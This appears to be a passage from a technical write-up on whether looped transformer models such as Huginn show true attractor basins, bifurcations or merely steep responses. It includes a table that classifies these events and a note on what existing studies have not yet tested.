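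These regions resemble basins of attraction but may not be. The output of an ordinary transformer is a single function of the activation, which can be flat in some places and steep in others without any attractor. The regions also appear to be much larger than the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear, so crossing from one piece to the next doesn't by itself explain them.

| Event | What changes | Evidence needed |
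|---|---|---|
| Steep response | The output changes rapidly but continuously | Intermediate outputs appear when the steps are small enough |
| Switch between basins | The starting state crosses a boundary while the rule stays the same | The two sides end at different attractors after many loops |
| Bifurcation | The prompt or weights change, and an attractor appears, disappears or loses stability | The analyst follows that attractor through the change |

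Running a looped model for more loops can distinguish a basin boundary from a steep response. Near a basin boundary, each loop pushes states on opposite sides further apart. If each loop multiplies their separation by 1.5, ten more loops make the transition about 58 times narrower. If states on both sides converge to the same attractor, the difference in output fades instead. An ordinary transformer has no further loops to run, so its sharp boundaries count as steep responses in this classification.

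Kim's experiments make these distinctions in small networks. None of the studies of Huginn, Ouro, Parcae or the retrofitted models described here tracked a fixed point while the prompt changed gradually, so we don't know whether the personality prompt that produced more orbits in Huginn made fixed points unstable or moved states into the basins of existing orbits.
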